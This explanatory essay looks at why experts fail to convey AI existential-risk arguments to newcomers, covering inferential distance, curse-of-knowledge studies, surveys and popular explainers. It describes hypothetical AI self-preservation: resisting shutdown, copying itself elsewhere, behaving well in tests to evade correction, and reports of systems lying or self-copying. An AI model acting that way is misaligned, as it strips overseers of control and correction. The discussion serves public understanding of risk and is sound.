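# Explaining AI Risk to Newcomers: Inferential Gaps and Introductory Materials

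## What is an inferential gap, and why do experts underestimate it?

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often have to explain their concern to someone new to the ideas behind it. Suppose a researcher tells a neighbour that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so building one could end in human extinction. The neighbour asks why people would not just switch it off. The researcher replies that the machine would see this coming and stop them. The neighbour knows of no reason why a machine would care whether it stays on, so the reply sounds like a film plot, and the conversation moves on.

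The researcher left out two steps. One is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine would not necessarily care about people. The other is instrumental convergence, the claim that machines with very different goals would have reason to use the same means, such as staying switched on. The researcher's reply is a fairly ordinary inference to someone who holds both ideas but sounds like a non sequitur to someone who holds neither.

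*Inferential distance* is the number of steps a listener must take before a claim makes sense to them. The neighbour needs at least two such steps to understand the researcher's reply. An *inferential gap* is the set of steps that the audience needs but the explanation leaves out. Closing the gap makes the claim intelligible, but the neighbour could learn the missing ideas and still think the researcher is wrong.

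The field's vocabulary also adds to the gap. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, though definitions vary. A superintelligence would far exceed humans at nearly all such tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, so the term also covers some futures in which people survive.

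### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced the idea of inferential distance in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). The essay begins with early humans, who lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, and passed on everything they knew by speech and memory. Everyone in a band shared the same background knowledge. A woman who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why water was good to drink. She might have to explain one new concept, but never two at once. No band had specialists whose conclusions were a hundred steps of reasoning away from what everyone knew.

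Yudkowsky thinks this left people with expectations that now mislead them. In such a band, someone who makes a claim with no visible support is probably lying or foolish, because there is no body of knowledge unknown to the listeners that could support it. If the speaker then grows indignant at not being believed, listeners naturally conclude that the speaker is crazy. The speaker makes the reverse mistake of assuming that anyone who fails to see something obvious must be slow or deliberately stubborn.

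So both speaker and listener expect the distance to be short. Yudkowsky writes that when an explanation fails, he usually sees the speaker going back one step when two or more are needed, or the listener expecting to see in one step what takes several. The researcher in the example went back only one step. When asked about the off switch, the researcher answered that the machine would stop you, but that claim depended on two ideas the neighbour lacked.

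His own example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This argument carries great weight with a physicist, because physicists have learned from the history of their subject, from Newton to Einstein, how much simplicity counts for in a theory. Most people lack this background. To them the argument is mildly interesting but not much help in understanding office politics or fixing a car, and a biologist who treats it as decisive looks arrogant. The biologist thinks the argument is crushing and decides that non-scientists are idiots. The entry on inferential distance in the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, lists what the biologist would have to explain first: what evidence is, why some kinds are worth more than others, and what does not count as evidence. The biologist could bring up the fossils only after explaining all this, and a short conversation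 doesn't leave enough time.

Yudkowsky concludes that an argument has to lay out a path that starts from what the audience already knows or accepts. He warns that a speaker who visibly puts more weight on a point than the audience yet has reason to will look crazy, even if the point is sound. He also warns that a speaker who hints that the audience is a dozen steps behind will look condescending, so announcing the gap is a poor remedy.

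The AI-risk debate has a problem similar to the biologist's. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* cites the economist Robin Hanson's point that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs tend to develop an internal language. Sceptics mostly don't bother to learn it, so they object to the general plausibility of the conclusion rather than to the specific arguments.

### Aiming too high, and hearing an echo

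In *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls a conversation with the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who had once written about his field at a much lower technical level than usual, thinking that academics in other fields or even reporters might find it useful. It became one of Merkle's most popular papers among specialists in the field. Yudkowsky had a similar experience with his introduction to Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. He wrote it for elementary schools but received grateful letters from undergraduates, journalists and professors.

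Yudkowsky later saw that the essay had failed partly because it assumed readers knew what a probability was, gave one example per idea, and set no exercises. A reader pointed out in the comments that the essay asks for the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram, given that 1% of women her age have the disease, the test catches 80% of cases, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. (The answer is about 7.8%, which surprises many adults.) Yudkowsky replied that he could have followed the problem at seven. He had known that other children were worse at mathematics and had adjusted for it, but not nearly enough. He calls this self-anchoring, which means modeling other minds as slightly altered copies of one's own. He advised aiming several levels lower than seems right. In the comments, Hanson suggested trying the explanation on people at the intended level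 to see what works.

*Double Illusion of Transparency* (2007) suggests that such feedback can also mislead. In December 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing in an online chat channel that the useful work words do is a disguised form of Bayesian inference. One listener, who had been telling people that Bayes was "the secret of the universe", did not follow. Yudkowsky explained the prerequisites, then their prerequisites, and finally Bayes's theorem itself. The listener could not use it to work out how likely a yellow fruit is to be a banana. He kept confusing this with the probability that a banana is yellow.

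The *illusion of transparency* is the tendency to overestimate how well others grasp what we mean. Yudkowsky decided that he had suffered from it. He had assumed that listeners understood his words as he meant them, and that they still meant the same thing when they repeated those words in a slightly different order. Because they seemed to agree, he didn't notice the gap as long as the conversation stayed at the level of slogans. He also concluded that nobody had taken up his ideas about AI because those ideas rested on earlier ideas about reasoning, which rested on others, and he had explained none of them.

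People seem to expect this sort of breakdown to be obvious. In preparation for the study *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, researchers described to 20 college students and professors a person who suddenly starts talking mid-conversation as if in a different conversation. All 20 thought the partner would notice. The researchers give several reasons to suspect that partners can miss or ignore even such a large lapse.

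A reader replied to Yudkowsky's post that the most common reason something is hard to explain is that it is nonsense. A failed explanation feels much the same to the speaker whether the listener lacks background or the idea is nonsense, and a speaker can easily cite inferential distance to dismiss a critic who has understood perfectly well.

### What experiments have found

Anecdotes about one man's conversations do not establish a general tendency. Psychologists and economists have looked for one under controlled conditions, though with tasks much simpler than explaining an argument.

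The best-known demonstration is from 1990, when Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, had some participants tap the rhythm of familiar songs such as "Happy Birthday" on a table while others tried to name them. *Tappers and Listeners* reports that the tappers expected listeners to recognise the song half the time, but listeners did so only 2.5% of the time, so the tappers were off by a factor of 20. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocks. But a rhythm without a melody is an exceptionally bad way to convey a song, and tapping more carefully would not have helped much, so the size of the error may not carry over to conversation.

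*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) summarises four experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar in which participants read a story about two people talking that ended with an ambiguous remark. Some participants had private information that made the remark sarcastic, and others had information that made it sincere. They then judged how the person addressed, who had neither piece of information, would take the remark. Participants tended to think that this person would recognise the intention they themselves knew about. *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021) describes a similar finding by Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who used a voicemail in which a speaker says he can think of no better way to spend his Tuesday evenings than at a dancing class. Readers who had learned that the class was dull overestimated how sarcastic the message would sound to its recipient.

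The *curse of knowledge* is a close relative of the illusion of transparency. It is the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something one knows, and the phrase entered the literature with Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They give it an exact form. Let X be some quantity, let I₀ be the information a less informed person has, and let I₁ be everything in I₀ plus something more. The better-informed person has to guess what the other will predict. The right guess is simply E(X | I₀), the best forecast from the poorer information, and whatever else the guesser knows should make no difference. Camerer and colleagues suppose that people instead land somewhere in between:

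guess = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

When w = 0 there is no curse, and when w = 1 the guesser behaves as if everybody knew what the guesser knows. If less informed people would predict earnings of $3 a share and the guesser knows the true figure is $4, a guesser with w = 0.5 will expect them to predict $3.50.

To measure w, the economists asked 51 students at the Wharton business school to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from analysts' reports. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in and guessed, for money, the first group's average prediction. Their guesses leaned towards the true figures. The report on Diamond Shamrock illustrates how this can happen. It mentioned in passing that an acquisition had cut the 1979 earnings of $3.37 by about 30 cents and would matter less the following year. That remark looks like an obvious hint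 to a reader who already knows that the 1980 figure was $3.66, but other readers have no particular reason to stop at it.

Paying participants for accuracy did not remove the bias, and neither did feedback. Thirteen participants learned the correct answer after every guess and did no better than the 19 who did not. That is a very small group, though, and the 2021 paper just mentioned, subtitled "How feedback improves perspective-taking", reaches the opposite conclusion. Participants' judgements showed about half as much bias when they traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, apparently because the less biased traders were somewhat more active. Someone explaining AI risk in conversation has no such market to correct their judgement.

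The curse of knowledge is probably real but modest, and later attempts to measure it have mostly made it look smaller. In a study that Susan Birch and Paul Bloom published in 2007, adults read about a girl called Vicki who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers. Participants who knew that the violin was now in the red container, which stood where the blue one had been, gave a 34% chance that Vicki would look there first. Participants who knew only that the violin had moved gave a 23% chance, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations (d = 0.47). In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014), Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven larger versions with about 3,000 participants in all. The effect did not appear in the first, and the pooled estimate was d = 0.20, less than half the original. They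 concluded that a bias of this size would have relatively little influence on how people take one another's perspective in real life. The last and largest of the three experiments in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (2018) found a larger effect on the same kind of task, with d = 0.33 or d = 0.46 depending on how the researchers treated the data.

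It is hard to say how much this should worry anyone who uses the curse of knowledge to explain failed conversations. In the violin task, participants know which fact Vicki lacks because the story has just told them. An AI researcher talking to a neighbour often hasn't noticed that instrumental convergence is an idea people have to learn, which seems a more serious handicap than failing to set aside something they know the neighbour doesn't know. But no experiment described here tests that, or asks anyone to explain a chain of ideas. Together, the experiments give decent support to the general claim that people overestimate what others have grasped. The more specific observation, that speakers go back one step when they need to go back several, still rests largely on Yudkowsky's experience.

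### Does prehistory explain it?

The evolutionary explanation is a separate and weaker claim. Speakers could misjudge inferential distance as Yudkowsky describes even if life in small bands had nothing to do with it. The LessWrong wiki entry separates the two claims and attributes the evolutionary explanation to "some people." Yudkowsky's post gives a plausible account of ancestral life and describes a modern habit that would fit it, but it offers no evidence that people inherited an expectation of short inferential distances.

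The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long most tasks will take, could also explain why experts underestimate the gap, without any appeal to prehistory. Yudkowsky's story about the chat channel fits this explanation at least as well as it fits his own, since he was shocked to discover that properly explaining a complicated subject takes months or years, with textbooks and teachers. Experts' expectations may also come from experience. Someone who has spent years among colleagues with the same training will expect to be understood quickly, while someone who has often argued with people of radically different beliefs may overestimate the gap and give up on explanations that would have worked.

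Tests would distinguish between these explanations. If the cause is a planning error, people who record how long their past explanations took should improve. If the cause is spending time with like-minded people, specialists who regularly teach beginners should misjudge less than those who talk only to one another. If the cause is an inherited expectation, it should appear in nearly everyone. Which explanation is right matters little to someone writing an introduction to AI risk, because they all support the same advice to start further back.

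### Beliefs as a network

A missing belief can block every belief that depends on it. In *An intuitive explanation of inferential distance*, Acton (2017) describes a person's beliefs as points in a network, most of which depend on others. In part of his simplified network, belief A supports C, which supports F and G. Let C be the belief that trees exist and F the belief that apples grow on them. If a speaker tries to pass on F to someone without C, the listener asks, "What are trees?" Evidence about apples, however good, will not help until the listener has C. The speaker thought F was one step from what the listener already believed, but it was two. The speaker has to go back and supply C first, perhaps by pointing at a tree. Without C, the listener cannot reach G either, or any other belief that depends on C.

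The neighbour's difficulty is of this kind. The claim that a superintelligence would resist being switched off depends on instrumental convergence, and further claims depend on that one. For example, testing such a system might not expose its aims, since a system with reasons to avoid correction could have reasons to behave well during the tests. More detail about the later claims will not help someone who is stuck at the earlier one.

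*Too Many Metaphors*, a post on how to communicate AI safety, describes how its writer got past such a block. The writer had some familiarity with alignment, and had read the computer scientist Stuart Russell and listened to a few podcasts with Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* then prompted the writer to look up the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Both made immediate sense, and the danger of a sufficiently intelligent system without alignment seemed to follow from them. This is only one reader, but a motivated one who was immersed in the debate for a research project and was still missing these two ideas.

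Acton acknowledges that his tree is tidier than anyone's actual beliefs. In a real network one belief can have several supports, so a person may come to worry about AI without either of these ideas, for example by trusting someone who already worries about it. Acton also distinguishes between adding a belief where the listener has none, which is often fairly easy, and displacing a belief that excludes the new one, which is much harder. His dialogue illustrates the harder case with a person who now insists that there is no such thing as a tree, and that the plant with the apples is an unusually large fern. The neighbour may be in this second position. People who have never heard of the orthogonality thesis can still have a view on the matter, perhaps that anything clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise enough to leave it alone. An explainer who assumes they have no view will miss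 the belief that blocks the new one. Acton suggests asking questions first, out of real curiosity about what the other person thinks, and building from the point where the two networks diverge.

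## What must a newcomer accept before the case for AI risk makes sense?

It is easier to find the point where two people's beliefs diverge with a list of the beliefs that matter. The neighbour lacked two of them, but the full argument that people could lose control of a powerful AI system needs about seven:

1. Developers train modern AI systems and do not write their behaviour line by line.
2. Developers cannot read a system's goals off the finished product.
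3. AI systems may come to exceed humans at most intellectual tasks.
4. A highly intelligent system will not necessarily have good goals (the orthogonality thesis).
5. Many different goals give a system reason to keep power and stay switched on (instrumental convergence).
6. People could find such a system hard to stop.
7. Competition discourages the companies that build these systems from being careful.

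Another writer might divide the argument differently. Each step also has at least one decent objection that remains after a newcomer has understood it.

### Training and hidden goals

Many people start with a picture of AI that leaves out training. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, reports a Searchlight Institute survey that asked Americans what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. In the survey, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a human in the background writes the reply. Only 28% chose the right answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%. To someone who thinks a chatbot follows a script, the fear of losing control makes little sense, because whoever wrote the script can rewrite it.

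A model starts as a very large set of random numbers. A training program gives it an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the examples and decide what counts as success, but they don't write the rules the finished model follows. A newcomer who understands this can still say that choosing the examples gives developers a good deal of control. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that people have long used and improved biological products without understanding how they work.

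Newcomers must also accept that developers may not know what their system is trying to do, because different goals can produce the same good behaviour. Suppose developers reward a system whenever users rate its answers as helpful. It may learn to help people or to get high ratings, and nobody can tell which until a flattering lie would earn a better rating than the truth. The developers can look at the numbers inside the model, but these have no labels. Researchers are trying to work out what the numbers mean, and one reader who commented on AI Impacts' work thinks this is going fairly well.

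A more basic objection is that the system may not have goals in the sense the argument needs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. The list above therefore also assumes that people will build systems that pursue goals by themselves. Companies already sell AI "agents" that carry out long tasks, which makes this assumption easier to believe, but finishing a task for a user is still quite different from having a goal that outlasts the task.

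### Exceeding humans

People often judge future AI by the AI they have used. One American quoted in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, could not get Siri to take dictation reliably and so felt that dangerous AI was not close. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.) A newcomer must accept that the rate of progress matters as well as the current level, and that there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at human ability. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate growth that compounds, among the barriers to taking extinction arguments seriously. Something that doubles every year is 32 times its original size after five years, but a person who adds the first year's increase each time will expect it to be only six times as big.

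Nobody can promise that a trend will continue. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Field published these results in February 2025, and respondents might well answer differently now.

The objection I'd expect to last longest is about power, since a system could be cleverer than people without being able to dominate them.

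AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them store and share what they learn.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis separates skill at reaching a goal from the choice of goal. People who expect a clever machine to be wise tend to confuse the two. In losing chess, a variant of the game, the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins. A program that plays it well has to look ahead just as carefully as an ordinary chess program, and looking further ahead will never change its goal to keeping its pieces.

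This only establishes what is possible, and a critic can accept it and still ask what is likely. Language models get their abilities from human writing, so they may pick up human values from it too. The commenter on AI Impacts' work says that the argument for hostile goals was a lot more compelling when machines seemed unlikely to understand language, and that today's models already have a fairly sophisticated grasp of human motivations. The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist does. That reply is correct, but it doesn't establish which goals training will produce.

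Instrumental convergence is harder for many people to accept because they think only living things want to survive. One respondent to the Rethink Priorities survey thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it feels no emotion. But someone who wants to open a restaurant and someone who wants to cure a disease both have reason to raise money, whether or not they like money. In *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, Aguirre applies the same reasoning to any highly competent agent with a goal, which would have reason to seek power and resources and to stay switched on.

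A critic can reply that it doesn't apply to a system that answers a question and then stops. Aguirre says that in the right circumstances, even today's "passive" systems have consistently tried to do things like copy themselves or lie. The critic may then ask how closely those circumstances resemble ordinary use.

Machine learning specialists are often unfamiliar with this idea too. In Field's survey, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which contradicts the detailed results.) The participants who knew least about such concepts were the least concerned. This is consistent with the view that explanation changes minds, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only about 10% of those Field emailed responded, so the sample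 may also be unrepresentative.

### Stopping it, and wanting to

One respondent to the Rethink Priorities survey, who said they did not fully understand AI, asked why people could not just shut off the computer running it. The question assumes that an AI runs on a single machine with one plug. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies run the most powerful systems in data centres and are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* imagines an engineer at OpenAI finding that GPT-4 was secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. To shut it down, the company would have had to turn off ChatGPT and several services through which other businesses used the model.

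The same blog describes officials who left a rocket outdoors as a hurricane developed, because moving it would have caused a long delay. They kept telling themselves the forecast was fine until it was too late. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a system might act too fast for anyone to react, that people might depend on it, and that somebody has to decide who "we" are.

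A newcomer who rejects instrumental convergence could still accept that a widely used system would be hard to switch off, since hardly any of that difficulty requires the machine to resist. But people can prepare for it. The blog Conscious Entities considers a computer that runs air traffic control, where pulling the plug would be dangerous, and suggests simpler back-up systems and ways to run key equipment by hand. This seems a good answer to dependence, though not to a system that works against the preparations.

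Competition may be the step that needs the least explaining. In a June 2026 CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans trusted the companies developing AI tools "a little" or "not at all". A newcomer may not have considered that well-meaning companies face the same pressure. If one company delays a product to test it and its rivals do not, it loses customers and the rivals' products come out anyway. Each company then has reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer everyone to slow down. The commenter on AI Impacts' work argues, however, that competition need not be intense or last long, because a few similar companies in one American state dominate the field and depend on a supply chain with many choke points.

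### One claim explained twice

Take the claim that a superintelligence would resist being switched off. With one step back, the explanation is a single sentence:

> A superintelligent AI would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off.

AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* quotes an even shorter version from Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* describes survival as one of many instrumental goals that will arise in any sufficiently intelligent, goal-directed system. These answers work for a reader who already thinks the machine pursues a goal that its makers did not entirely choose. Someone who thinks programmers wrote the machine's instructions will say they should have included one to switch off when asked.

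With three steps back, the explanation has to start from training:

Engineers build a modern AI system by starting with a huge set of random numbers and adjusting them repeatedly until the system does its task well, rather than by writing instructions for how it should behave. Suppose a supermarket trains a system this way to manage its deliveries, and each adjustment favours whatever gets groceries to customers on time. The finished system is very good at this. Its makers hope it also has the other goals they want, such as doing what the staff tell it, but they can't look inside to check, and being clever won't give it those goals. A system that plans well will look for anything that could make deliveries late, including a traffic jam or a manager who switches the system off at noon. If it could stop the manager, perhaps by running a copy of itself on another computer, it would have the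 same reason to do so as it has to send a van around the traffic, even if it had no fear of death.

This is nearly ten times as long, and it reaches the weaker conclusion that the system has a reason to resist but won't necessarily do so. The reader can also see where to object, since the supermarket could train the system to stop when told to.

Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction from the people who made it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes such a system as humble, meaning that it asks people whether they really want what it is about to do and changes its plan when they object. AISafety.info says it is not clear how to make a goal-directed AI corrigible, even in simple cases, though it grants that a calculator is perfectly corrigible and that some modern language models arguably are. We don't yet know whether obedience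 learned in training would last in a far more capable system that pursues goals of its own.

### The arithmetic of a long argument

If a listener has a 0.8 chance of accepting each of six steps, and accepting one doesn't affect the chance of accepting the others, the chance of accepting all six is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. At 0.9 per step, it is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so an explainer who convinces nine in ten listeners of each step still loses nearly half of them. A seventh step would lower the two figures to 0.21 and 0.48. Likewise, someone who thinks each of six independent steps is 80% likely to be true should give only a 26% chance that all six are true.

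But the steps are probably not independent. In Field's survey, people who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correct sum multiplies the chance of accepting the first step by the chance of accepting the second *given the first*, and so on:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5)

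A listener who has accepted the earlier steps may find the next one natural. If the first figure is 0.8 and each later one is 0.95, the result is 0.62. If everyone who accepts the first step accepts the rest, the result is 0.8.

The result also depends on how finely the writer divides the argument. A step with probability 0.8 should split into two steps of about 0.89 each, but a listener might well assign 0.8 to both, which lowers the combined probability to 0.64. Rejecting this chain also doesn't show that AI is safe, because there may be other routes to disaster.

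AI Impacts sets out ten arguments for existential risk from AI, each with counterarguments, and invited readers to vote on them:

1. *Competent non-aligned agents*: people build capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and the systems gain power.
2. *Second species*: humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities would dominate humans.
3. *Loss of control via inferiority*: people hand over decisions to AI because it makes better ones, until they no longer control the future.
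4. *Loss of control via speed*: events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices.
5. *Human non-alignment*: AI gives some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic.
6. *Catastrophic tools*: AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them.
7. *Powerful black boxes*: powerful systems that nobody understands have undesired consequences on a huge scale.
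8. *Multi-agent dynamics*: AI intensifies forms of competition that leave everyone worse off.
9. *Large impacts*: AI will change a great deal, and large changes generally bring a higher chance of large risks.
10. *Expert opinion*: the median members of several expert groups often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at somewhere between 0.4% and 5%.

The argument about catastrophic tools depends on neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence, so someone who cannot see why a machine would try to stay switched on can still follow it. If three independent arguments each had a 26% chance of persuading a listener, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%.

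Assuming that the ten arguments are independent, though, makes the case look stronger than it is. AI Impacts acknowledges in a footnote that its arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or rest on independent evidence. A listener who doubts that AI will ever become very powerful will reject most of the ten at once. Some of the shorter arguments are also weak. AI Impacts itself criticizes the argument from large impacts, objecting that electricity production also has enormous effects, but nobody considers electricity companies an existential risk for that reason.

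### What people say in their own words

The Rethink Priorities survey gives some idea of which steps people have trouble accepting. The researchers asked 1,101 American adults, recruited online, whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and why. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. For the 342 people who disagreed, one researcher sorted the answers into themes and a second checked the sorting. An answer could fit more than one theme. The last column below matches each theme to the steps in the argument.

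| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Step it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | None directly |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Often none stated |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Exceeding humans |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Training, or stopping it |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | None directly |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | Exceeding humans, or instrumental convergence |
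| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | None directly |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | Stopping it |

At most about 14% gave a reason about control, capability or a physical body, the objections that explanations of training and the off switch address most directly. One wrote that AI "will only do as programed." Far more people thought other problems mattered more, and explaining instrumental convergence does not address that objection.

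The statement's wording probably inflated that theme, because it invites people to compare AI with nuclear war. Many who said "not yet" treated this as settling the matter, perhaps assuming there would be time to respond later. The researchers also warn that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations. The sample was young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed, and was not weighted to represent the country.

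Newer surveys provide more information about why people worry about AI than about why they do not. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults. Its chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 57% rated the risks to society as high or very high. Asked for their main reason, 27% of this group mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections, 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, and 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. The man Pew quotes on control feared that society would be too slow to regulate the technology, which is a different worry from a machine resisting its makers. Only 6% of Americans rated the risks as low, too few for Pew to analyse their reasons.

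In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had Claude interview 80,508 of its users. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 6.7% raised existential risk, a category that included AI becoming uncontrollable, while 21.9% raised the loss of human autonomy. The about 11% who expressed no concern tended to compare AI to electricity or the internet, or felt confident that people would adapt. The respondents had already found Claude useful, and Claude sorted their answers, so the shares are weak evidence about the general public.

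Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, it estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that offered a list of causes, about 17% chose it. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible, or that they do think of it but fear looking silly. Explaining the missing steps might help the first group, while the second may mainly need to hear that other people take the idea seriously.

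## How do written introductions and FAQs supply the missing steps?

A writer explaining AI risk has to guess which of these steps a reader lacks, without being able to ask as one could in conversation, and different readers will lack different ones. The best-known written explainers deal with this in quite different ways. Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015) is a very long, two-part illustrated essay by the blogger Tim Urban. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) is a list of questions and answers. AISafety.info, started by the AI safety YouTuber Rob Miles, is a far larger FAQ whose answers link to one another. Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, which began in 2024, is a series full of comics, with notes that readers can open or ignore. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is an ordinary book with a website of further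 answers.

### One path or many

Urban's Wait But Why essay takes all readers through the same sequence of ideas. It begins with a man brought from 1750 to 2015, who might die of shock. To shock someone else as badly by bringing them to 1750, he would have to fetch them from about 12,000 BC, because life changed so slowly before then. This example makes it easier to believe that progress speeds up. Part 1 then applies the idea to AI, ending with machines that reach human level and may quickly surpass it. Part 2 covers what a superintelligence could do, when experts expect one, and how wonderful the results might be, including an end to ageing. Urban turns to the danger only after this, so readers are well over halfway through the essay before they reach the orthogonality thesis.

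Someone who announced a shorter version on Product Hunt, a site for new products, put the original at 23,532 words, or about an hour and a half of reading. A reader who stops after Part 1 has read a long argument that AI could soon exceed humans, the third of the seven steps, but has missed the explanation of why that would be dangerous.

Urban keeps people reading with jokes and drawings, and puts his digressions in blue boxes. The box on nanotechnology contains another about "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have eaten every living thing. Eric Drexler, who coined the term, later emailed Urban to say that the idea belongs with the zombies. A newcomer can't easily tell which boxes are safe to skip. None of the seven steps needs nanotechnology, but Urban's main story ends with tiny robots releasing poison gas, so a reader who finds such machines far-fetched may well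 reject everything else too.

Even so, people who introduce others to AI risk have liked Urban's essay. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why* on the Future of Life Institute's website, called it a perfect primer for the layperson. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has recorded it as one of its readings.

Alexander's FAQ is about a third as long, at roughly 8,000 words. Its 23 questions are numbered hierarchically, so that an objection to an answer comes directly beneath it. Question 2 is whether it is too early to worry. The answer mentions a "fast takeoff", so 2.1 is what that means, 2.1.2 is why anyone would expect one, and 2.1.2.1 is whether this is just following a trend line off a cliff. A reader who already expects rapid progress can skip to question 3, on why a single program in a computer would be dangerous. Later questions cover why it would be hostile, whether there are easy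 fixes, and what to do.

Readers can stop after any answer, but some later answers depend on earlier ones. Someone who skips to 5.1, on whether we could turn the machine off, finds the answer "No" followed by an argument about calculating digits of pi. Alexander introduced that example under question 4, where he also explained why a machine with that goal would want more computers.

AISafety.info, originally called Stampy, collected questions that viewers had left under Miles's videos and passed them to volunteers to answer. Writers and editors now draft answers in shared documents. A published answer usually links to related questions, so visitors can read one short page or continue for hours.

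This suits people who know what they want to ask, unlike the neighbour in the first section. The neighbour could open the page on turning the AI off, read that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead, and still wonder why a machine would care about coffee. A link to instrumental convergence would help, but readers have little reason to click on it unless they suspect they're missing an idea. *Too Many Metaphors* was written by a reader who looked up the two missing ideas after an essay by Yudkowsky had pointed to them. A commenter on Alexander's FAQ called Stampy pretty shallow, even more so than the FAQ. That may be unfair to a site designed to give short answers, but it's probably how the site looks to anyone who reads two pages and stops.

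Case solves part of this problem with optional notes inside the text. A reader who doesn't know a term can open a note, read the explanation, and return to the sentence, while readers who know the term can leave it closed. The main text still has one order, starting with the history of AI and leaving the problems and proposed solutions for later parts, so a reader who stops after the first part is in much the same position as one who stops halfway through Urban. Habryka (2024), in *"AI Safety for Fleshy Humans" an AI Safety explainer by Nicky Case*, recommended the series when only the first part was out, and noted that it was not yet very in-depth.

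The book requires the most commitment from readers. Its three parts present the argument, an invented story of how an AI might escape and win, and what the world should do. Because the order is fixed, each chapter can rely on the one before it, which no page on AISafety.info can do. Yudkowsky and Soares leave many objections to the book's website, which arranges the answers by chapter. That keeps the book to roughly 250 pages, but a reader with a paper copy who thinks "why not pull the plug?" has to go online for the fuller reply. The title, which has itself caused a dispute, will put some people off reading the book.

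### Answering objections in order

Newcomers who doubt that AI is hard to control usually suggest a fix, hear what is wrong with it, and suggest another. Alexander builds his fifth question around this habit.

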